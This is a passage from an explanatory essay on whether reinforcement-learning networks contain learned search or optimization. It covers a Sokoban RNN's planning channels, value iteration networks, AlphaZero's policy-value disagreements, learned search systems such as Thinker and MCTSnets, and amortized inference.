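| Resolve the conflict at (2,2) | (2,2), (3,2) | (4,2), (4,3) |

In the second stage, "push down" spreads forward from the box to (3,2) and backward from the target to (2,4). "Push right" spreads the same way to (2,3) and (4,2). The walls stop "push down" from spreading to (4,2) and "push right" from spreading to (2,4). The fragments now form two complete routes, which conflict only at the box's square.

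Suppose the activations there are $d = 0.52$ for down and $r = 0.50$ for right. A simple rule for competition doubles each activation, subtracts the other, and keeps the results between 0 and 1:

$$d' = 2d - r, \qquad r' = 2r - d$$

This rule and its numbers are illustrative. The gap triples each round, so the activations go from 0.52 and 0.50 to 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24, and finally 1 and 0. The box will go down first, and the squares on the other route lose their support and fade. Without the subtraction, both activations would reach 1 in the first round and the conflict would remain. The same thing happened in the real network when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing directions.

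To carry out the plan, the agent stands at (1,2) and moves down twice, pushing the box to (4,2). It then walks around to (4,1) and pushes the box right twice. As the box moves, the new observations erase the completed parts of the plan.

The two routes exist as overlapping marks on the board, and the procedure chooses between them at one square. No part of it lists the routes, calculates a total for each and picks the higher.

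### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network they studied is a mesa-optimizer, and that it shows mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. Others had already described language-model-style networks as mesa-optimizers because these networks appear to fit a linear regression to examples in their input, but Taufeeque and colleagues consider that hardly agentic.

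By their account, a search algorithm needs four components: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore, and a value function for choosing among the results. They identify the extension kernels as the transition model and the activations in the path channels as the value function, since these activations spread positive and negative information along a route and determine which route is kept. The evidence that routes compete is particularly strong because it comes from both the weights and an intervention. The Sokoban network learned its own mechanism for choosing between routes, whereas Leela's probabilities may interact only through the final step that programmers designed.

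The evidence for the value function is more debatable, because the path activations don't measure a route's length, and the network usually chooses short routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They placed both routes in the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter one. If each extra square takes one more step, choosing the longer route lowers the reward by about 0.6. The network would rarely face this choice in normal play, because longer routes take longer to build.

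This result does not rule out that the network is searching. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, extends all routes one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. It always finds a shortest route without scoring routes by length, because it checks shorter routes before longer ones. The network's preference for short routes arises in a similar way.

The result matters more for the requirement that an optimizer explicitly represent its objective. The network meets this requirement in part, since some channels represent the targets, and obstacles produce negative values that count against a route. But its preference for short routes is not explicitly represented, so whether the network counts as an optimizer depends on how strictly one applies the definition.

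It is also unclear what the activations mean. Monte Carlo tree search uses separate numbers for the estimated value of a move and the decision to play it, but the path channels use one number for both whether a move is in the plan and how strongly the network favours it. A high activation could therefore mean that a route is good or that it is nearly settled. The experiments show that activations determine which route wins, which fits both readings.

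The state representation is incomplete too. The network plans for each box separately and doesn't seem to represent how the whole board would look after a series of pushes. Sokoban is difficult largely because boxes get in one another's way, so much of the network's skill may come from parts that nobody has explained. The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels. They also don't know how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, and a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

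In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not carry out a search. They had failed to find a value for each plan with a probe, and had seen no sign that the network represented several plans at once. Their later work did find two complete routes active at the same time. It also found a value for each plan, but only if the strength of a route's activations counts as its value.

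The presentation of the later work also changed. *Interpreting learned search* is subtitled "finding a transition model and value function in an RNN that plays Sokoban". Taufeeque and colleagues published the 2026 conference version as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, subtitled "a Mechanistic Description of Planning in a Sokoban RNN". Its abstract says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", calls the algorithm "planning-like", and doesn't mention a value function. Both versions describe the same mechanisms, so the change looks like more careful wording rather than a retraction.

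On the scale of evidence, the network clearly meets the first two levels. It is the strongest candidate discussed so far for the third, since it represents competing routes and has a mechanism that selects one. It partly meets the fourth, because only part of its selection criterion is explicit. Its choice of the 13-square route shows that this criterion can differ from the training objective, as the fifth level requires, but only in a situation the researchers constructed.

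The network's value estimate should reflect the step penalty, because training pushes it to match the total reward and so it has to account for how many steps remain. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably produces this estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. If so, the value estimate depends on the plan rather than the reverse.

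## Can a value function reach its estimates by planning?

The Sokoban network probably takes its value estimate from a plan held in its path channels. A value function could also do the planning itself, by evaluating possible futures and outputting the value of the best one.

A value function that plans is a different concern from the better-known danger of a planner exploiting a value function's errors. Such exploitation occurred when Chang and colleagues added a search to the robot-control agent MR.Q. The more options a planner scores, the more errors it can find. The value function does not need to search for anything, and a lookup table with one inflated entry could do the same harm. Errors that a planner exploits are therefore not evidence that the value function is planning. A value function that plans could give accurate estimates throughout training and still contain a second optimizer,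 with a criterion that no programmer wrote.

### Computing value by local updates

Under the best possible play, the value of every state satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for an action and $P$ is the probability of each next state. A state's value is the reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. The estimates converge to $V^*$.

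Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions that a given policy would take gives the Bellman operator used to define value equivalence. Grimm and colleagues note that applying this operator repeatedly converges to the policy's true value from any starting guess. Evaluating a fixed policy this way is look-ahead without search, because only the version with the maximum compares alternative actions. Either kind of look-ahead could help MuZero's value function, which has to predict the results of play guided by a search.

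Consider a corridor of ten squares with an exit at one end. Leaving through the exit earns a reward of 1, all other steps earn nothing, and the discount is 0.9. If square 1 is next to the exit, the true value of square $d$ is $0.9^{d-1}$. Value iteration fills in these values one square at a time:

| Updates | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
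| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Suppose each layer of a network performs one update and passes information only between neighbouring squares. A network with $L$ layers then outputs the correct values for the $L$ squares nearest the exit and zero for the rest. With six layers, its output is correct for square 6, at 0.59, but is 0 instead of 0.53 for square 7. An agent on square 8 would have a value of 0 on both sides and so no reason to walk toward the exit.

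Recurrence extends the range without adding layers. Three layers that run three times before each move, as in the Sokoban network, could cover nine squares before the first move and reach a tenth before the second.

The limit applies only to this method. Attention can link distant squares directly, so a network could compute where one step leads from each square, then combine the results to cover two steps, four, eight and sixteen. Those four doublings would cover the whole corridor. A network could also skip the propagation by measuring the distance $d$ and outputting $0.9^{d-1}$. This shortcut gives the exact value in an empty corridor but fails when a wall forces a detour. Researchers need layouts where the shortcut and planning give different answers to test whether a value function plans.

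### Networks with planning built in

Researchers have designed several networks with a planning computation built in, whose parameters are learned in training. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) implements value iteration as a stack of network layers. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) introduces a network that estimates value by running an internal model forward. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) puts a small tree search inside the value function.

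| Network | Designed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | The number of updates, and the form of each one: a convolution followed by a maximum over actions | A reward for each square, the weights that stand for movement, and the final choice of action |
| Predictron | The repeated internal step and the formula that adds up rewards | The internal state, what a step does to it, the rewards, discounts and values, and the weight given to each depth |
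| TreeQN | A tree of all action sequences up to a fixed depth, and the formula that passes values back to the root | The encoding of states, the effect of each action, the rewards and the values |

Tamar and colleagues trained their network to copy optimal moves on maps with random obstacles, without giving it the value of any square. On new 28×28 maps, it reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network and 76.6% for one whose first layer spanned the whole map. Moving information across the map in one step evidently could not replace their network's repeated updates.

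The network learned strongly negative rewards at obstacles, a positive reward at the goal and slightly negative rewards elsewhere. Its movement weights are the same at every square, so they cannot represent walls as impassable. Training compensated by penalizing walls heavily. The network therefore plans with an objective that no programmer wrote and that misdescribes the world, although it usually leads to the right moves. In principle, a long enough detour could have a lower total reward than a route through a wall. The planning procedure is hard-coded optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, not a learned optimizer.

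Depth limited these networks much as it does in the corridor. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* that the original design never succeeded in 35×35 mazes when the route took more than 60 steps. They blamed both its limited depth and its fixed movement weights. Their replacement computes separate movement weights for each square from the map, and with 5,000 layers it handled routes of 1,800 steps. During training, they also scored the moves suggested by intermediate layers, which gave it more guidance than the original had.

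An ordinary deep network might learn the same updates without being designed to. Tamar and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving each layer its own weights, so the network had to learn each update separately. On 16×16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with all the training data and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) kept the repetition but replaced the hand-designed update with an LSTM, a general-purpose recurrent unit. According to *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021), this version was more accurate, learned faster and trained more reliably. Repetition with shared weights therefore seems to help more than the exact form of the Bellman equation, although the LSTM may have learned something other than value iteration.

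The Predictron leaves still more to training. Its internal steps need not match steps in the real environment, and its estimate after $k$ of them is

$$g^k = r^1 + \gamma^1\left(r^2 + \gamma^2\left(\dots + \gamma^{k-1}\left(r^k + \gamma^k v^k\right)\right)\right)$$

Training compares the network's estimates with real outcomes but never checks its internal states or rewards. In one experiment, the network predicted which squares of a maze a fixed policy would visit. It built its answer in order from the starting square, although it had been trained only on completed paths. Silver and colleagues wrote that "sequential plans emerged spontaneously". The network used two internal steps for an easy path and more for complicated ones.

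These plans only predict the route that a given policy will take. The Predictron's model has no actions, so it looks ahead without comparing options. In a simulated game of pool, Silver and colleagues made the comparison outside the model, by having the network rate 256 possible shots and playing the one it rated highest. This pocketed 27 balls in 50 games, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

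TreeQN compares actions, and its results show that a network may rely only loosely on a planner built into it. It outscored a standard deep Q-network in eight of nine Atari games. In Seaquest, the standard network scored 3,465, a one-step tree scored 9,302, and a two-step tree scored 8,241. Much of the benefit may come from splitting a value into a reward and the value of the next state, which even the shallowest tree does. Deeper trees helped more clearly in a box-pushing game.

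Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees and found that agents often did not take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. The branches may still have been plans, since an agent that replans at every step may have good reasons to change course. But training rewarded accurate values and rewards, not faithful plans, so the network could use the tree as general-purpose computation. The researchers also tested a deep Q-network with two extra layers that shared weights, roughly a tree without branches or reward predictions. It did worse than the standard network in five of the nine games, so extra repeated layers alone did not reliably help.

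### When the policy and the value disagree

AlphaZero's policy and value outputs share most of one network. If that network planned internally and both outputs used the result, they should usually agree. The loss doesn't enforce this agreement, because it compares each output only with its own target.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) examines AlphaZero on solved games, where the true value of each position is known. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play optimally, but its value function was severely wrong in about 4% of legal positions, confidently predicting a loss where the true value was a win, or the reverse. Errors were largest in positions rarely or never reached in training. In some positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value function predicted a loss.

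To measure such disagreements, they converted the value function into a second policy, which evaluates the position $s'_a$ after each move:

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}, \qquad D = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

$\pi_p$ is AlphaZero's usual policy, and the misalignment $D$ is zero when the two match. To find weak spots in larger games, the researchers had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself using the moves it rated worst. They kept the endgame positions where the squared value error exceeded 1, which means the network had mistaken a win for a loss or the reverse.

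| Game | Positions found | Average squared error | Misalignment | After modified training (error, misalignment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 | 1.20, 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.975 | 1.29, 0.425 |

An error of 2.63 is equivalent to rating a won position at −0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1. The modified training sometimes chose moves with $\pi_v$, and it added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped positions for which the value function gave inconsistent estimates.

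The averages come from positions selected for being bad, so they don't measure how often AlphaZero errs in normal play. Misalignment can also be above zero when both outputs are completely right. If one move wins and five lose, for example, $\pi_v$ gives the winning move a probability of only 0.60, which makes $D$ about 0.52. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, a version of AlphaZero trained from random positions had almost no severe value errors but even higher misalignment than the standard version. Grupen and colleagues also define $\pi_p$ by the search's visit counts, so part of the gap may be between the search and the network.

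The individual contradictions are better evidence. A value function that looked even one move ahead would not predict a loss when the next move wins. So in these positions, either the value output wasn't looking ahead or its look-ahead was failing. The networks had only two to four residual blocks, and a larger one might behave differently. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the disagreement is reversed, and the policy is wrong while the value output is right. Finding look-ahead in a policy is therefore little evidence about whether the value function in the same network also looks ahead.

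### Tests of ordinary value functions

Interpretability researchers have studied policies much more than critics, the value networks that help train a policy. Few studies have directly tested whether a critic plans, and they mostly change the critic's input or depth instead of looking for future moves in its activations.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested the critic of a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. They changed one feature of a situation at a time and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so a critic that only associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate for a diamond whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 situations, the critic gave its highest estimate when the diamond and the pickaxe were both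 present. It also rated a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

The critic has therefore learned some of the game's rules. But in the diamond test, the agent was already facing the diamond and needed only one action to collect it, so a learned rule about two visible objects would be enough to explain the result. Another result suggests that the critic uses a heuristic. Giving the agent the inventory from a later stage of the same game, with nothing else changed, lowered the estimate in 89.1% of games. Each achievement gives reward only once, so the critic can use a full inventory as a sign that little reward remains.

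Critics can also account for more distant obstacles. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) compared critics of different depths in a maze where the agent first has to move away from its goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values near the start, apparently because the goal was close in a straight line, even though a wall stood between the start and the goal. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path around the wall. In a related maze, agents trained only on journeys of up to 3 units. Those with 4 layers solved only the easiest of the longer test journeys, at 4 units, while those with 64 layers sometimes solved the hardest, at about 6 units.

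The critic's design makes a search for a route unlikely, even though this looks like an example of the corridor argument. One network encodes the agent's state and action, another encodes the goal, and the estimate depends only on the distance between the two encodings. Neither network receives the other's input, so neither can search for a path from the state to the goal. The deep critic must have stored the layout of the maze in its weights during training. Depth also didn't help agents that used temporal-difference learning, a more common way to train critics, which moves each state's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

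The clearest case of a network computing values by a learned iterative procedure comes from a task designed to require one. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer to evaluate policies in unfamiliar environments and found that it learned to carry out temporal-difference learning within a single forward pass, while its weights stayed fixed. This procedure is close to a learned optimizer, but it only improves a prediction of value, because the policy is given and the transformer doesn't choose actions.

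## What happens when the search procedure itself is learned?

In TreeQN and value iteration networks, training sets the parameters of a planning procedure that programmers wrote. Other systems also learn parts of the procedure itself, such as which states to examine, when to stop exploring a line and how to combine the results. Their designers intend training to produce a search, so what it searches for is more uncertain than whether it exists.

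### Learned guidance for a fixed search

MuZero extends its search tree one action at a time, which wastes simulations when several actions in a row are obvious. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps MuZero's tree search and adds a network output that proposes an option, a sequence of actions that the search can treat as one move. The option continues as long as the product of its actions' probabilities stays above 0.5. If each action has a probability of 0.8, the product is $0.8^3 = 0.51$ for three actions and 0.41 for four, so the option contains three actions. The dynamics network predicts the state at the end of the option in a single call.

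On 26 Atari games, options of up to three actions raised the mean score from 923% to 1,054%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Scores improved in 20 games, and the average search tree deepened from 14.5 steps to 20.7. About three quarters of the options repeated a single action. With options of up to six actions, the median depth in Hero fell from 19 steps to 7 while the deepest trees grew from 50 steps to 276, so the options also changed where the search looked far ahead.

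The search still compares moves with MuZero's selection formula, and the agent still uses visit counts to choose which one to play. The option network only proposes candidates, so it resembles a policy prior more than a learned optimizer.

Dyna agents use a world model to train their value function rather than to choose the next move. The agent picks a state, has the model predict the result of an action there, and updates its value function as if this had really happened. In *Adaptive Search Control through Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Burega (2024) defines search control as choosing these starting states, and argues that designing a good rule by hand is usually infeasible in a new environment.

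Burega, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Gradient Search Control*, had the agent learn a probability for each starting state. Let $\bar\theta(\eta)$ be the value function's weights after practice, where $\eta$ sets the probabilities, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after one further update from real experience. Training adjusts $\eta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\eta) = \lVert \hat\theta - \bar\theta(\eta) \rVert^2$$

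while treating $\hat\theta$ as fixed. The loss is small when practice has left little for real experience to correct.

They tested this in a T-shaped maze whose reward switches between the two ends of the crossbar every 600 episodes. The model predicted a reward of 0 or 1 at random at both ends, so practising there was harmful. The learned probabilities of practising were low at the ends and also in the stem, where values don't depend on which end has the reward. With this fixed model, the agent came a close second to one using probabilities the researchers had designed with knowledge of the maze. When the agent had to learn the model too, it did better than the hand-designed version.

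In a larger maze with two rooms, the agent often practised from the doorway between them. This surprised the researchers, because the doorway's value does not change when the goal moves. They could not fully explain the learned preference, even though the loss was written explicitly and the learned part was only a list of probabilities. The list only sets where Dyna's fixed procedure starts and does not search for anything itself.

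### A tree search made of networks

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the outline of Monte Carlo tree search but replaced most of its formulas with networks. In place of the visit count and average result at each node, an MCTSnet stores a vector $h$, and training determines what the vector represents. One network reads these vectors to choose a path down the tree, and another creates a vector for each new state. A backup network then revises the vectors on the way back up:

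$$h_{\text{parent}} \leftarrow h_{\text{parent}} + g \cdot f$$

Here $f$ is a proposed change and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that can block it. The network computes both from the parent's vector, the child's vector, the action and the reward. After the last simulation, a readout network turns the root's vector into a move.

Guez and colleagues trained all of these networks together to predict the moves of a conventional tree search that used about 2,000 simulations per step. Gradients can't pass through the choice of path, so they trained that choice with reinforcement learning, rewarding each simulation for the fall in prediction error that followed it. Giving more credit for immediate improvements worked better, because it is hard to tell how one early simulation affected the final move.

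With 25 simulations in an exact simulator, MCTSnet solved 84% of Sokoban levels. A conventional search with a learned value function solved about 30% with the same number of simulations and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. Adding a learned policy prior to the conventional search raised its score to about 65%. MCTSnet did worse with a sham simulator that always returned the current state, so it does use the future states it visits. But a version that chose its paths at random still performed reasonably well, so much of the improvement seems to come from how the networks evaluate and combine states rather than from which states the search visits.

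MCTSnets are a stronger candidate for a learned optimizer than OptionZero, because networks control both the exploration and the comparison. They are also harder to interpret, because an MCTSnet stores vectors instead of an average result that would show its estimate of a branch's value. Guez and colleagues compared designs by performance and did not decode the vectors.

### Thinker: imagining as a kind of action

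*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) has no hand-written search rule. It combines a game and a learned world model into a single environment. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each step, it chooses an action for the world model to simulate and decides whether to return to the real position afterwards. A forced reset limits each imagined path to five steps. The agent could learn to try every short sequence of actions, imitate Monte Carlo tree search or ignore the model.

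After each imagined step, the agent receives the world model's hidden state and a compact summary of what it has explored. For the actions available at the real position and at the current imagined one, the summary gives the number of visits and the mean and highest returns found so far. The return of an imagined path of $n$ steps from the real position is

$$g = \gamma \hat r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^n \hat r_n + \gamma^{n+1} \hat v_n$$

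where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $\hat v_n$ is the estimated value of the last state. The world model also provides a base policy, trained to imitate the agent's real moves. This creates a training loop similar to MuZero's.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the imagined actions, the resets and the real moves together. Imagined steps earn no game reward, so an imagined action becomes more likely only if better real results tend to follow it. The discount for each imagined step is $\gamma^{1/20}$ (about 0.9985 in Sokoban), so that 20 steps reduce later rewards as much as one normal move would.

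In the main experiments, agents also received a bonus for finding imagined paths with higher returns. The bonus fell to zero over the course of training and was never used to train real moves, because an agent could otherwise collect it by standing still and imagining good plans. Agents trained without the bonus did about as well, so the game's reward alone was enough for them to learn the search.

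After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 95% of levels. The same learning algorithm without imagined steps solved 57%, MuZero 21% and the DRC agent 93%. Thinker took about seven days to train and the DRC agent two, though the other agents usually train on at least ten times as many frames. Monte Carlo tree search in the trained agent's world model needed 1,280 simulations to match the agent's performance with a 20-step stage.

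Across 57 Atari games, Thinker's median score was 261% of human level with imagined steps and 102% without them. The trained base policy alone scored 160%, so search still helped after training. The gains were largest in games with fast-moving objects. In Seaquest, it scored 432,855 with search, while its base policy scored 32,993. Thinker did poorly in games where a single action changes little, such as Ms. Pacman, because a five-step plan covers too short a time. LASER, another agent of the time, had a higher median score of 431%.

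### What Thinker's plans look like

Thinker's world model predicts whole screens, so researchers can watch the agent plan. In one Sokoban position, the agent imagined four paths that pushed different boxes toward targets. Their final returns were 6.39, 6.45, 7.56 and 6.01, and the agent followed the third path for its next five real moves.

Chung and colleagues analyzed 20,000 such stages. The agent was more likely to reset after reaching a state with a poor predicted return, for example after pushing a box where it could not retrieve it. Monte Carlo tree search ends each simulation at the first new state, but Thinker usually continued several steps past it. It searched deeply and narrowly, following a promising plan until the plan went wrong or reached the depth limit.

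The agent's real move usually had the most visits or the highest return. Of the statistics tested, the highest return on any path starting with a move best predicted whether the agent would play it. In one setting, Monte Carlo tree search played the most-visited move over 80% of the time, but only about half of those moves had the highest return.

Other experiments tested which parts the search needs. Replacing the imagined actions with random ones made performance much worse, so the agent had learned something useful about what to explore. Removing the summary statistics only slowed learning and slightly lowered the final score, because the agent's recurrent memory could keep track of earlier paths. When both the statistics and the memory were removed, the agent failed to learn to plan. It also failed without the base policy and value estimates, even when it had a memory. Training can therefore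 produce the search procedure, but in these experiments the search still needed a learned estimate of which states are promising.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), measured how informative such plans are by training a predictor to name an agent's next five Sokoban moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor was given the most-visited path in the search tree. Thinker's imagined paths improved accuracy by a similar amount, but the DRC agent's activations helped only moderately. Bush and colleagues suggest a reason. The DRC agent stores its plan by square, and it is usually unclear which planned path it will follow next, so their probes for its action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than a baseline.

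The paths that researchers can see may not be Thinker's whole search. The agent also reads the world model's hidden state and has its own memory, so it could evaluate some continuations inside its network without imagining them step by step. Chung and colleagues think it probably uses the hidden state but did not study how.

### Learning to search from written examples

A transformer can also learn a search procedure by learning to write out its steps. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the steps of $A^*$, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. $A^*$ always extends the position $n$ with the lowest $c(n) + h(n)$, where $c(n)$ is the cost of reaching $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost. The training text recorded each position the algorithm added or extended, with its $c$ and $h$ values, and ended with the solution.

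Even with a tenth as many examples, models trained on these traces did better on mazes than larger models trained only on solutions. On more than 90% of test mazes, they reproduced traces thousands of tokens long without a mistake.

The researchers then sampled several traces for each puzzle and kept those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal solution. Further training on these traces produced Searchformer, which solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles optimally, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than $A^*$.

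This second stage makes the criterion less certain. A model that copies $A^*$ exactly also copies its rule for choosing the next position. But the further training selects only for short traces and optimal solutions, so Searchformer might still write down costs and estimates while choosing positions by another rule that shortens the traces. Success rates and trace lengths don't show which rule it uses.

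### A proof that reward alone can produce a search

In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a simplified transformer can learn to search without examples. The agent explores a hidden tree in which each node has either $k$ children or none, and one of the childless nodes, or leaves, is the goal. The agent sees only the current node's identity and whether that node is an internal node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move up to the parent or down to one of the children. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the episode ends if it makes the same move twice from the same node.

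The agent learns randomized depth-first search. It goes down a randomly chosen untried branch, turns back at a wrong leaf, and leaves an internal node after trying all its children. Two attention heads produce this behaviour. One retrieves the moves already made at the current node and lowers their scores. The other retrieves the node's label, which raises the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lowers it at an internal node.

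The following scores, for $k = 3$, are illustrative. At an internal node, the label adds 1 to the score of each child and subtracts 3 from the score of going up. The moves already tried share a penalty of 30.

| Situation | Each tried child | Each untried child | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No children tried | | 1 | −3 |
| One child tried | −29 | 1 | −3 |
| All three tried | −9 | | −3 |

The agent strongly prefers untried children until none remain, and then going up has the highest score. A penalty of 9 would also steer it away from a single tried child, which would score −8. But once the agent had tried all three children, each would score −2, above the −3 for going up, so it would repeat a move and end the episode.

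This explains why training in the proof has two stages. In the first, the agent trains on trees of depth 1 and learns to avoid repeating moves and to leave wrong leaves. The root is the only internal node in these trees, so the agent never has to go up from an internal node. After this stage, its success rate on a tree of depth $l$ is at most of order $1/k^{l-1}$, because it gets stuck in the first branch it enters. The second stage uses trees of depth 2 and trains only the penalty for moves already tried. The agent then succeeds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on trees of any depth up to a limit $L$ chosen in advance, wherever the goal is.

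Even in the shallowest trees, a model earns reward for avoiding repeats and backtracking from wrong leaves, which eases the reachability problem for gradient descent. But the researchers chose the order of the training trees, set most of the attention weights to zero and assumed that the representations of different nodes do not overlap. The proof also requires a large $k$, a small learning rate and a goal that is equally likely to be in any branch. Results from small experiments agreed with the proof on trees with three children per node and up to four levels.

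If some branches are more likely to contain the goal, the fastest strategy is to try the most likely ones first. Yang and colleagues proved that a suitable discount on later rewards makes this strategy optimal and that their transformer can carry it out. The evidence that training produces this strategy comes from experiments, not from the convergence proof.

The result is a learned search algorithm, but not clearly a learned optimizer. The agent explores by moving through the real tree, not by comparing possible futures internally, and it has no score for how good a node is. Because reaching the goal ends the episode, the network never has to choose a move there, and its weights for the goal label stay at zero. It succeeds by leaving dead ends and not returning to them, without representing the goal.

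### Which criterion does the search follow?

In MCTSnets, Thinker and Searchformer, a learned optimizer is the intended product rather than a hidden side effect. How much researchers know about its criterion varies:

| System | What guides the search | What researchers know about the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OptionZero | MuZero's formula, with learned options and values | The formula is written down, but the values are learned |
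| Meta-gradient search control | Learned probabilities of starting states | The loss is written down, and researchers plotted the learned preferences |
| MCTSnets | Learned vectors and networks | Not examined |
| Thinker | A learned policy that sees returns and visit counts | Compared with the agent's choices, but not tested by intervention |
| Searchformer | A learned trace that includes costs and estimates | Copied from $A^*$ at first, uncertain after further training |
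| Yang and colleagues' transformer | Rules for avoiding repeats and turning back | The weights are known, and none of them scores outcomes |

Thinker fits the 2019 definition best. It generates alternative plans, receives a score for each and usually acts on one of the best. This meets the third level on the scale of evidence and gives substantial support for the fourth.

Chung and colleagues argue that training imagined and real actions on the same reward ensures that planning and acting have the same objective. The shared reward does give them the same training objective but, as in the maze of red doors, it doesn't determine their internal objective. Even an agent that always followed the highest imagined return would inherit any errors in the learned values.

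Thinker's criterion would be unusually easy to test because the agent receives the return statistics as inputs. Researchers could raise the return for one branch, leave its visit count and imagined screens unchanged, and see whether the agent switches to that branch. The published analysis compares the agent's choices with the return statistics but does not alter the statistics.

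## Is amortized inference a kind of optimization or a substitute for it?

An inference network produces its answer in a single pass instead of running a new optimization for each input. A network that has replaced the optimization may respond to unfamiliar inputs differently from one that performs the optimization internally.

### Two ways to infer a hidden cause

Suppose an agent observes $x$ and wants to know its hidden cause $z$. For example, $x$ might be the reading of an unreliable thermometer and $z$ the true temperature. Bayes' rule gives the answer, a distribution called the posterior:

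$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}$$

The denominator adds up the contributions of every possible cause, which is usually too much to compute. Approximate inference instead takes a distribution $q(z)$ of some simple form, such as a bell curve, and adjusts it to resemble the posterior. The usual score for $q$ is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\right] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right)$$

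The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the posterior. It is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed $\log p(x)$, the log probability of the evidence. Raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior, and the first expression for the ELBO can be computed without knowing the posterior.

One way to maximize the ELBO is to adjust $q$ separately for each observation. The other is to train an encoder, a network with weights $\phi$ that takes $x$ as input and outputs a distribution $q_\phi$. Training looks for the weights with the highest average score over many observations:

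$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\, \mathrm{ELBO}(q;\,x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{ELBO}(q_\phi;\,x)\right]$$

Training the encoder takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each new observation needs only one pass. The computation used in training is spread, or amortized, over all later uses.

Let $z$ be the temperature in degrees above the seasonal average, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The thermometer reads $x = 4$, with an added error that also has variance 1. The posterior is a normal distribution with mean 2, halfway between the average and the reading, and variance 0.5. If $q$ already has the correct variance and a mean of $m$, the slope of the ELBO is $4 - 2m$. In the table, $m$ starts at 0 and moves by 0.25 times the slope at each step. The shortfall is the KL divergence, which here is $(m-2)^2$ nats (the unit of information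 for natural logarithms).

| Steps | Mean $m$ | Shortfall in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 |

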